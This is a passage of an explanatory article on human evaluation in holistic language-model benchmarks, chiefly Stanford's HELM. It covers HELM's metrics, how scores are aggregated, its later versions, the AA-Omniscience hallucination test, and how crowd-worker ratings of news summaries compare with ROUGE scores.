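# Human evaluation in holistic, multi-metric benchmarks of language models

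## What a holistic benchmark is and where people enter it

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, each of which consists of a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's outputs. Most benchmarks test one skill and produce one score for it, usually a measure of accuracy. A holistic benchmark covers many uses of a model and scores each by several standards, such as accuracy, robustness to typing errors, fairness across dialects and toxicity.

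The best-known holistic benchmark is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University released it in November 2022 and later built a family of benchmarks on the same software. Programs compute nearly all of HELM's scores. Human raters judged the outputs of six of the first 30 models, on two kinds of task. But people shape every score, because they choose the tests and supply most of the answers that the programs compare with the models' outputs.

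### From one score to a score matrix

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, is a typical benchmark of the older kind. It asks questions about short passages from Wikipedia. A program measures how much the words in each of the model's answers overlap with those in a stored answer, and the model's score is the average over all questions. A single score per model makes it easy to rank models on this task, but it doesn't measure how well they do on other tasks.

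GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines nine tasks. A model receives a score for each task, and the average is its overall result. GLUE covers more tasks than SQuAD, but all its scores measure the same quality, how well the model did the task.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with a table called the score matrix, with scenarios as rows and metrics as columns. A scenario is a use of a language model, defined by a task, a domain and a language. One example is answering questions in English about clinical notes that doctors write today. They represent each scenario by a list of test items so that it can be tested. A metric is a rule that turns the model's outputs on a scenario into a number that measures one quality.

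One of the three principles that guided the design was broad coverage with stated gaps. The team first mapped the tasks, domains and qualities it would ideally test, then implemented a feasible part of the map. Readers can therefore see what is missing, such as languages other than English.

The next principle is to apply several metrics to each scenario. Earlier benchmarks often tested toxicity, for example, on a separate set of prompts, which does not show how toxic the same model is when it summarizes the news. Applying all metrics to the same scenario makes it possible to see trade-offs between them.

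The remaining principle is standardization, which means testing all models on the same scenarios under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, even after Liang and colleagues compiled results from many earlier papers. HELM raised this share to 96.0%. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common. Even where two models had results on the same dataset, the numbers were hard to compare because scores depend heavily on the set-up. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when each answer option came in a separate prompt, but only 30.2%, close to guessing, when all options appeared in one prompt.

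The first version of HELM tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 scenarios. Sixteen of these are core scenarios, on which the team aimed to measure seven categories of metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The other 26 are targeted scenarios, which isolate one skill or risk, such as reasoning or the reproduction of copyrighted text. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario, and about 17.4 million queries, which produced more outputs than any team of raters could read.

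Sixteen core scenarios and seven metric categories make 112 cells, of which the team filled 98. Eight of the 14 empty cells are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model only picks an option and so writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two scenarios that ask for summaries of news articles. Robustness and fairness tests alter the input slightly and check whether the output is still right, but it is hard to specify how the correct summary should change when the article is altered. Summarization has more empty cells per scenario than any other task, and it is one of the two tasks for which the team used human raters.

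Liang and colleagues point out that model A will usually be better in some cells of the matrix and model B in others, so nobody can call one of them better overall without deciding which cells matter more. A company that wants to run a model on mobile phones, for instance, should give more weight to efficiency.

### One question through the pipeline

Liang and colleagues' running example, an anatomy question, shows how a cell of the matrix comes about. It belongs to MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis.

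In the scenario, this item consists of an input (the question) and four references. A reference is a stored answer that a program compares with the model's output. Each option is a reference, and homeostasis is labeled "correct".

The next step is to turn the item into a prompt. The prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, followed by solved examples, five by default. One is a question about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, with its answer, C. The test question comes next, with its options lettered A to D, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The solved examples are the same for all models and for all questions in a run.

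The software sends this prompt to the model with the temperature set to 0, which makes the model choose its most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. It also limits the output to one token, the small unit of text in which models write, so there is room for only a single letter. The metric "exact match" gives the item a 1 if the model returns D and a 0 otherwise.

Accuracy on this scenario is the average over all anatomy questions, which is 0.571 in the paper's illustration. The software also sends the model altered versions of the questions. Accuracy falls to 0.551 with typing errors and similar changes, and to 0.524 when the dialect or the social group in the text is changed. The probabilities the model assigns to its answers give a calibration error of 0.221. The software computes all these numbers from the same stored labels, without anyone reading an output.

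Comparing a model's answer with a stored one works well for multiple-choice questions, because each has one right answer and the model can only give a letter. But an article can have many good summaries, and a program can only check how closely the model's summary resembles the stored one. The more freely a model can write, the more a benchmark depends on judgments of quality that a simple comparison cannot provide.

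### Where people enter

In a holistic benchmark, people choose what to measure, provide the references and labels, rate outputs, use the model, and check the automatic judges.

The HELM team (Liang and colleagues) chose what to measure before testing any model. It drew its tasks from the subject areas of a large 2022 conference on computational linguistics and kept those it considered user-facing. It drew its list of desirable qualities from the topics of AI conferences and mainly kept those that a tester can measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone, without knowing how developers built the model or in what social setting people use it. This condition removed user experience, trustworthiness and creativity. The team lists user experience among the missing metrics that deserve priority, and suggests that polling larger and more diverse groups than academics could improve the list of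 qualities.

People also write the references and labels. For one of the news scenarios, the reference is the bullet-point summary that CNN provided with its article. For film reviews, the label comes from the reviewer's own rating of the film from 1 to 10. The dataset counts 4 or lower as negative and 7 or higher as positive. Labels can take much more work. In one search scenario with only 43 queries, annotators judged the relevance of more than 9,000 pairs of query and passage. Annotators do this work only once, and the software then reuses their labels for every model, including models built later.

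By human evaluation, most people mean rating outputs, where a rater reads what a model wrote and judges it. Some raters are crowd workers hired online for short tasks, and others are experts with professional knowledge of the subject. Unlike a label, a rating applies to one output of one model, so each new model needs new ratings. The HELM team preferred methods that scale and used raters where it saw no adequate substitute. Bommasani, Liang and Lee nevertheless called human evaluation "essential in some cases" in *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that announced the benchmark.

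A person can also use the model instead of reading finished outputs. The participant works with the model on a task, often over several exchanges, and the researchers record the result or the participant's experience. The first HELM contains no such test, and Bommasani and colleagues name human-model interaction as one of its gaps.

Finally, people can check an automatic judge. HELM scores toxicity with Perspective API, a program that classifies text as toxic or not. Liang and colleagues used it despite what they describe as established flaws. Later benchmarks often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare the outputs of other models. In both cases, human raters can judge a sample of the same outputs. Researchers can then measure how often the automatic judge agrees with them, which helps show how far to trust its scores on the rest.

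Raters and LLM judges evaluate outputs in a few standard ways. An absolute rating scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Researchers can average these scores across outputs and see whether a model is good or merely better than its rivals, but one rater's 3 may be another rater's 4. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids differences in how raters use a scale, but the result is only relative, so the preferred output may still be poor.

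A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with points, by which a rater grades an output. A rubric for medical advice might give two points for naming the right drug and take one away for omitting a dangerous side effect. Raters can use a rubric for absolute ratings or comparisons, and in both cases the person who writes the criteria makes some of the judgments that the rater would otherwise make.

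### How far raters agree

Two people who judge the same outputs will not always give the same verdicts. The simplest measure of their agreement is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which their verdicts match. This number can mislead because raters also agree by chance. Suppose two raters each call about 82% of outputs acceptable. Even if they assigned these verdicts at random, both would say "acceptable" for about 67% of the outputs (0.82 × 0.82) and "unacceptable" for about 3% (0.18 × 0.18), so they would agree on roughly 70%.

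Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 85% of the outputs, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If each rater instead accepted half of the outputs, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.7. Raw agreement percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

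Kappa in this form suits two raters and verdicts that fall into separate categories. Other measures serve other kinds of data:

- A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it can be perfect even if one rater always gives a point less than the other.
- Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of raters, to missing ratings, and to ordered scales, on which 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.
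- The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical ratings comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the raters or from noise.

The same measures apply when one of the two raters is an LLM judge. High agreement does not prove that the verdicts are correct, since two raters can share a mistake. Liang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for whole benchmarks. They call a measurement reliable if it does not depend too much on accidents such as who labelled the data, and valid if it reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. They concede that they lack uniform evidence of either for HELM's datasets.

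### From the first release to maintenance mode

Liang and colleagues intended HELM as a "living benchmark" to which they would keep adding scenarios, metrics and models. In practice, it grew through separate, smaller benchmarks. The chronology in systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* begins with HELM Lite in December 2023, a cheaper test of general abilities that omits the calibration, robustness and fairness measurements, so its results are closer to GLUE's list of scores than to the original matrix. HELM Safety followed in November 2024 and HELM Capabilities in March 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists papers on versions for image generators, for models that process images or audio, and for medical tasks.

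Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard from December 2025, is a late example of a benchmark in which people help create the test material but don't grade the answers. It combines seven existing Arabic benchmarks. Some of their questions come from school exams in several Arab countries, and one of the seven is a version of MMLU translated into Arabic by people. Grading is automatic, with a language model grading the open-ended answers in the ALRAGE task.

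On June 1, 2026, HELM entered maintenance mode. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software as their time allows, and the code and existing leaderboards remain public. The volunteers still accept widely used models and scenarios into the code, but the project no longer adds features or publishes new evaluations on its leaderboards. Stanford CRFM cited a "lack of bandwidth" for ending support for research collaborations, but gave no reason for the change as a whole. It named no successor and refers users who need active support to other open-source evaluation frameworks. Researchers can still run HELM on newer models themselves, although some scenarios may break as the outside services they rely on change.

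## How the automatic scores are computed and combined

HELM's software scores outputs without anyone reading them, but every score depends on judgments that people made earlier. Someone wrote the reference answer, decided that a typing error doesn't change the right answer, or listed words that stand for women and men. The seven metric categories differ in which of these judgments they use and in how easily their scores can be wrong.

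### Which qualities HELM measures

Liang and colleagues mainly kept qualities that a tester can measure with black-box access, meaning from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Seven of their 32 candidate qualities met this condition.

| What a tester would need | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how developers made the model | privacy, environmental impact, training efficiency and six others |
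| A model with a particular structure | explainability, credibility |
| Access to the model's internals | interpretability |
| Knowledge of the wider system around the model | security, reliability, transparency, maintainability |
| Knowledge of the social context | user experience, trustworthiness, creativity, emotional intelligence, accessibility, accountability, legality, morality, oversight |
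| Inputs and outputs only | accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, inference efficiency |

The rule was practical because 20 of the 30 models were not openly available, and a test that required access to a model's internals could not have covered them all. The team made an exception for training efficiency and environmental impact because some developers had published the necessary figures.

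The rule also removed much of the work that human raters could have done. Whether a story is creative or an assistant is pleasant to use depends on the reader or user, so a tester would have to ask them. The qualities that passed were also defined more narrowly. For example, most datasets don't record who wrote a text or whom it is about, so for most scenarios HELM's fairness score measures what happens when a program swaps certain words.

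### Accuracy

HELM uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for the usual measure of correctness in each scenario. The simplest is exact match, which the software applied to the anatomy question above. Quasi-exact match lowercases both texts and removes punctuation, extra spaces and articles before comparing them, so "The Beatles." matches "beatles". Both measures suit multiple-choice questions and classification, but if a label is wrong, they count correct answers as errors for every model.

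For short answers in the model's own words, HELM uses F1, a measure of word overlap. Precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question asks for the address of the pub in the BBC soap *EastEnders*, and the reference is "46 Albert Square, Walford, London E20". A model that answers "46 Albert Square" has a precision of 1, since all three of its words are in the reference, and a recall of 0.5, since it gives three of the reference's six words. Its F1 is 0.67. A model that gives the full address with the wrong house number scores 0.83, because five of its six words match, even though most people would accept the first answer and reject this one.

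Search scenarios need a different measure because the model's output is a ranking of passages. In one of them, HELM scores the model as 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so the score is 1/3 if that passage is third. In the other, annotators have graded passages by relevance from 0 to 3. HELM divides each grade by log₂(position + 1), adds the results, and divides the total by the highest total any order could give. If a model puts passages with grades 3, 0 and 2 in that order, its total is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) gives about 4.26, so the model scores 0.94.

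HELM scores summaries with ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that an output shares with the reference. In one XSUM item, the reference is a 21-word sentence reporting that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. A model might write "Two people died when a small plane landed on a beach near Lisbon." The article supports this summary, but the summary shares only two word pairs with the reference, "on a" and "a beach", so its F1 score is 0.125. A copy of the reference with "Portugal" changed to "Spain" shares 19 of 20 pairs and scores 0.95.

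A ROUGE score can also depend on an odd human judgment. XSUM's creators took the first sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary for the rest. A journalist wrote that sentence to open a news story, so it may contain facts that are missing from the rest of the article, which is all the model is given. Liang and colleagues concluded that automatic scores on both news scenarios largely failed to reflect differences in quality that they had observed themselves.

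### Calibration

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 comments a 0.7 probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM uses the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer as the model's confidence, and compares that answer with the stored label to determine whether it is right.

The program sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into ten groups, or bins, of equal size. It compares average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and the average gap is the expected calibration error (ECE):

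ECE = sum over all bins of (bin's share of the items) × |average confidence − share correct|

For example, suppose a model's answers are split equally between two bins. In one, its average confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the other, its average confidence is 0.6 and its accuracy is 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins, but underconfidence by the same amounts would give the same ECE.

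A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin, and reports a confidence of 0.5 each time, has an ECE of about zero. HELM therefore also tests selective classification, in which the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. One score is the accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers. Another is the average accuracy over all possible cut-offs. If a model's four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, its accuracy is 1 on the first answer, 1 on the first two, 0.67 on the first three and 0.75 on all four, for an average of 0.85. This score depends only on the order of the confidences. Many models tend to be less confident on the questions that are harder for them, even though their raw probabilities are off.

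A model's accuracy does not reliably predict its calibration. Liang and colleagues found that the more accurate of their 30 models had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag but smaller errors on OpenBookQA, although both scenarios test common sense.

### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, the software makes altered versions of each test item, with typing errors, common misspellings or changed capitals, and keeps the original as one of the versions. The item's score is the model's worst result on any of them:

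robustness = average over all items of the lowest score on any version of the item

With exact match as the underlying metric, a model that answers three versions of an item correctly and the fourth incorrectly gets 0 for that item. Robustness testing can lower scores substantially. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% under robustness testing.

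Part of such a drop can come from requiring the model to get every version right. A model that guesses on a yes/no question is right half the time, but if it guesses afresh on four versions, it gets all four right only about 6% of the time. Meta's OPT was close to guessing when it classified comments that mention Black people as toxic or not, with 51.3% accuracy on the originals and 8.8% robust accuracy. Its drop may come more from guessing than from the typing errors.

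This metric relies on a human judgment that the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. That judgment is safe for a misspelled word, and HELM uses only mild changes of that kind. For two scenarios, the team could also run the opposite test, because researchers had already rewritten some of the items so that the right answer does change, for instance by turning a positive film review into a negative one. A model that relies on superficial cues will still give the old answer. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University that was among the most accurate on the original film reviews, lost more than 8% on the rewritten ones.

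The fairness score uses the same worst-case calculation with different alterations. The software replaces words in standard American English with African American English equivalents, or changes names and other terms so that the text is about people of another race or gender. A model loses points if its answer becomes wrong. These substitutions work on almost any dataset, but they change only a few words in text that one group produced, so they miss other ways in which the writing of two groups may differ.

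Where a dataset records the group, HELM compares results on real texts instead. One scenario uses tweets and scores models in bits per byte of text, where a lower score means better prediction. OPT had the best overall score on this scenario, but it scored 1.506 bits per byte on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English.

The two summarization scenarios have no robustness or fairness scores because Liang and colleagues doubted that such scores would be valid. If the software changed a man's name in an article to a woman's, for example, the stored reference summary would still contain the old name. A model may also word its summary differently after a harmless typing error, and since the worst-case rule takes the lowest of several ROUGE scores, the result would mostly measure how much the wording varies.

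Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated across all scenarios. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to their method of measurement. The original item is always one of the versions, so a model's robustness score can't exceed its accuracy score. The rankings still differed in places. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, did considerably better on robustness and fairness than its accuracy would suggest.

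### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

Robustness and fairness concern how well a model does its task. HELM's bias metrics ignore the task and count words in everything the model wrote for a scenario. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with four sentences. Three are about a mathematician, and the fourth is about a father, son and daughter who play soccer. Together they contain five male words, such as "his" and "father", and two female ones, "her" and "daughter". The standard for zero bias is an equal number of mentions, so the program compares the observed shares, 5/7 and 2/7, with one half each:

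representation bias = 0.5 × (|5/7 − 0.5| + |2/7 − 0.5|) = 0.214

For two groups, the maximum is 0.5, which a model reaches if it mentions only one of them. To measure stereotypes, the program uses only outputs that contain a given word, such as "mathematician". The three sentences about the mathematician contain three male words and one female word, so the score is 0.5 × (|3/4 − 0.5| + |1/4 − 0.5|) = 0.25. HELM repeats this for a long list of professions and averages the scores.

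The results depend on word lists from earlier research. The gender lists have 20 male and 20 female words. The race lists contain surnames for White, Hispanic and Asian people. There is no list for Black people, and surnames that many Black Americans have, such as Williams and Jackson, count as White. The counts also don't reflect what a sentence means. "A woman could never be a mathematician" adds a female word next to the profession, which makes a mostly male set of outputs look less biased. Equal mention is also a choice of standard, and a faithful summary of a report on a women's football match would score badly on it.

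For toxicity, HELM sends each output to the Perspective API, which returns a probability that the text is toxic. The score is the share of outputs with a probability of 0.5 or more. The API's developers trained it on online comments labelled by crowd workers, so the score applies those workers' sense of what is offensive to text they never saw. The API scores each output without its context. The HELM paper's example of an output that counts as toxic is "son of an immigrant grocer", which completes a sentence about a politician's father. Liang and colleagues preferred the API to newer classifiers because other researchers had tested it heavily and documented its limits.

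HELM measures efficiency without judging the output. Training energy is the number of chips multiplied by their average power, the training time and a factor of 1.1 for cooling and other overheads. Training OPT took 992 chips at 0.4 kilowatts each for 33 days, which comes to about 346 megawatt-hours, or about 127 tonnes of CO2 at the local carbon intensity. HELM has no estimate for models whose developers published too little information. The time a model takes to answer depends partly on the provider's hardware and on how many other users are waiting. HELM therefore reports one estimate that excludes the waiting and, for models whose design is public, another that assumes the same hardware for all.

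### What later versions kept

HELM Lite, the lighter version released in December 2023, dropped most of these metrics. It tests only capabilities, so it omits bias and toxicity. Liang, Mai and colleagues write in *HELM Lite* that they dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because many newer models no longer reveal the probabilities of their answers. They also ran each test once, whereas the first HELM had used three different selections of solved examples.

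The first of these reasons is better than the second. Two metrics that nearly always agree add little information beyond what one provides, although the team's evidence for the agreement came from the 30 models of 2022. Calibration did not track the other metrics even in those models, and it was dropped because testers lost the access they needed to measure it.

HELM Lite kept exact match and F1 and added BLEU, another score for overlapping word sequences, for translation. These metrics caused a new problem with models trained to converse, which often put a correct answer inside a friendly sentence and had it scored as wrong or partly wrong. The team told the models in the prompt that following the format was critical, but this only partly helped. The team defends the strict scoring because another program might have to read the output. GPT-4 Turbo still ranked below the older GPT-4 because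 it followed the instructions less well. A human rater who looked only at the content would have missed or forgiven this fault.

HELM Capabilities, from March 2025, also measures only how well models do their tasks, with one score for each of five scenarios. Programs compute the scores for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, and for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. LLM judges score the other two scenarios. The HELM software offers more metrics than these leaderboards use, and Stanford CRFM still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity among them.

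### Whether a model guesses or abstains

Even without access to a model's probabilities, testers can check whether it answers questions when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience* to test this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

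Another language model sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference is 24.8. The answer "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain as not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, the two main scores are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

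hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. At the launch in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 (high) answered 39% of the questions correctly, the joint highest accuracy. But its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, and its index was about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower accuracy of 36% but answered only about 31% wrongly. Its index of 4.8 was the highest of the 36 models, and only two others scored above zero. Higher accuracy does not always come with a lower hallucination rate. Grok 4 matched GPT-5's 39% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 64%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a rate of 26%.

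The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering changes its score by p − (1 − p) on average, which is a gain only when p is above 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower this threshold to one third. A penalty nine times the reward would raise it to 0.9, which might suit questions about drug doses. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which can't be determined from the data.

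A model that abstained from every question would score 0 and would have placed fourth at the launch, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate has the same weakness, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero, so it is best read together with accuracy. Both scores are coarser than calibration error because they show whether a model declines to answer, but not whether it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

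People have a small part in this test. GPT-5 wrote the questions using authoritative publications and filtered them, and people reviewed the questions. Jackson and colleagues chose the grading model because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives did.

### From many scores to one ranking

The Omniscience Index combines right and wrong answers on a single test, but to rank models, a holistic benchmark has to combine scores from scenarios that use different metrics. The first HELM used the mean win rate, calculated separately for each metric. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate averages this over scenarios. A model with a mean win rate of 0.5 is as likely to win as to lose against a randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen scenario. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had a mean win rate above 0.9 for accuracy.

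HELM Lite also used mean win rate. Liang and colleagues doubted that it made sense to average scores as different as F1 and exact match, whereas a win means the same on every scenario. They acknowledged the drawback that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

Adding a model to the benchmark can change the order of two others whose own results stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B on one scenario and B beats A on another, so each has a mean win rate of 0.5. If the benchmark then adds model C, which comes last on the first scenario and between B and A on the second, A's mean win rate stays at 0.5 and B's rises to 0.75.

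| Model | Share of rivals beaten, scenario 1 | Share of rivals beaten, scenario 2 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B now clearly leads A, although neither model's answers have changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting extra models whose losses raise the ranking of its main model. The mean win rate also gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of 30.

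Later HELM leaderboards went back to the plain average that HELM Lite had rejected. HELM Capabilities ranks models by their mean score, and so do two leaderboards that Stanford CRFM (2025) released in September and December 2025, HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic. A model's mean score doesn't change when someone adds another model, but averaging brings back the problem of mixed scales. HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long inputs, averages five scores, including a ROUGE score for summaries of novels. The 11 models' ROUGE scores run only from 0.11 to 0.176, while their scores on one of the question-answering tasks run from 0.56 to 0.88. All five tasks count equally in the average, but the question-answering task can move two models' averages apart by almost five times as much as the summaries can.

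Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote the best summaries by this measure but ranked eighth by mean score, with 0.469. Amazon Nova Premier scored 0.500 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored 0.497. All three models have a mean win rate of 0.48 when it is calculated from the same published scores and a tie counts as no win.

Even within one scenario, an average gives easy and hard questions equal weight. HELM's software now offers an alternative, the Rasch model from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and the gap between the two determines the probability of a correct answer. Stanford CRFM fitted it to results from 183 language models on more than 78,000 questions. On one dataset of online comments, the estimated abilities ranked the models in the same order as their average scores. The Rasch model makes evaluation more efficient because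 the software can pick the most informative questions for each language model and so needs fewer of them.

People have to judge how much each scenario or quality should matter, because no formula can settle it. HELM Lite has two scenarios on mathematics, one on law and one on medicine, all with equal weight, which is unlikely to match what a hospital or a law firm needs. Weighting qualities is harder because they can conflict. In the first HELM, models with better fairness scores tended to show more gender bias, as measured by word counts. Of the 30 models, T0++, a smaller open model, had the worst toxicity record in head-to-head comparisons but was among the three with the least gender bias. Its rank against a model with the opposite profile depends on the relative weight given to toxicity and gender bias, which people will choose differently for a children's tutor and for a tool that drafts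 news reports.

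## What human raters did in the first holistic studies

When Liang and colleagues read the news summaries that models had written for HELM, they found them much better than the ROUGE scores suggested. For another task, writing disinformation, they had no automatic measure for much of what they wanted to know. So they paid crowd workers to rate outputs on both tasks. A year later, Stanford's benchmark for image generators gave raters a much larger role. The models in these studies are long outdated, but the ratings are still useful as a check on the automatic scores.

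### Six models out of 30

Human ratings for all 30 models would have taken too much time and money, so the HELM team limited them to six. It chose the models with the highest ROUGE-2 scores on its two news summarization scenarios, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. These were OpenAI's davinci and text-davinci-002, Anthropic-LM, Cohere xlarge, GLM and the largest version of Meta's OPT. The team used the same six for disinformation because summarization, which also requires a model to write at length, was the most similar task for which it had an accuracy score.

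The ratings began before all the automatic results were in. The results for TNLG v2 came later, and it had the highest ROUGE-2 scores on both scenarios. On XSUM it scored 17.9, compared with 15.6 for OPT and at most 14 for any other model. Raters never saw its summaries, although the team's rule would have placed it among the six models.

Later researchers have had to narrow their plans in the same way. The original design of *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated News Article Summarization* (2025) called for people to rate 27 models on ten articles each, but they rated only eight.

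### Ratings of news summaries

For each of the two news scenarios, the HELM raters judged 13 sets of summaries of the same 100 articles. Six sets came from the selected models, each prompted with five solved examples. Four came from OpenAI models that received only an instruction (zero-shot). Pegasus and Brio, two older systems trained specifically on these datasets, supplied one set each. The last set consisted of the reference summaries, which are used as the correct answers in ROUGE scoring.

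Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, rated each summary for $15 an hour. With 2,600 summaries, this came to 7,800 readings. The workers judged three qualities:

- Faithfulness is a yes-or-no question, whether the article supports everything in the summary. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
- Coherence, from 1 to 5, is how well the summary organizes its information.
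- Relevance, from 1 to 5, is whether the summary sticks to what is important in the article.

Liang and colleagues left out fluency because nearly all the outputs were fluent. The table gives seven of the 13 sets.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | coherent | relevant | XSUM: faithful | coherent | relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
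| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Brio | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| davinci, zero-shot | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| davinci, five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
| text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| text-davinci-002, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The references' poor scores were the most surprising result. On XSUM, raters found only 37% of them faithful to the article, the lowest share of all 13 sets. The only sets that scored below the references on any quality were the zero-shot summaries by davinci and the smaller curie, neither of which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. With 100 articles per set, the standard error of a faithfulness score is at most 0.05. The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 is therefore far too large to be sampling error,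 while the difference between Pegasus and Brio is too small to distinguish from it.

Summaries of an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag show what raters objected to. The CNN/DailyMail reference begins with a "rare tote" that is too exclusive for shops and mentions Hermès only in its last sentence, as a brand that two celebrities like. Its sentences were originally separate bullet points beside the article, so they don't form a coherent paragraph. The zero-shot davinci summary wrongly calls the bag the most expensive in the world and then adds a question about the article's main idea. The text-davinci-002 summary is plain and correct.

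### Why ROUGE and the raters disagreed

ROUGE compares a summary with the reference, while the raters compared it with the article. These comparisons give similar results only if the reference is itself a good summary of the article. XSUM's references may not be good summaries because they may contain details that the rest of the story lacks. A rater must call such a reference unfaithful even if the details are correct. A model that guesses such details can gain ROUGE points when a guess matches the reference, but its summary is unfaithful whether or not the guess matches.

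The ratings fit this explanation. When text-davinci-002 had only an instruction, raters found 97% of its XSUM summaries faithful. With five of the dataset's references in the prompt as examples, the share fell to 77%. For Pegasus and Brio, which were trained on far more of these references, the shares were 57% and 58%. Because Pegasus and Brio are different models, only the drop from 97% to 77% isolates the effect of the references. The examples did improve text-davinci-002's coherence on XSUM, from 2.78 to 4.69, because without them it often failed to follow the instruction.

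Summaries with higher ROUGE scores tended to get lower human ratings in only part of the data, although Liang and colleagues described the two as anti-correlated. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on HELM, give a more detailed picture in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. Their study includes the HELM ratings of summaries and ratings for six more combinations of model and prompt. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ratings matched ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Kendall's tau is based on whether ROUGE-L and the raters put each pair of systems in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on all pairs, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none.

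| Quality | CNN/DailyMail: rating of references | Kendall's tau | XSUM: rating of references | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Coherence | 3.20 | 0.48 | 4.13 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 3.94 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

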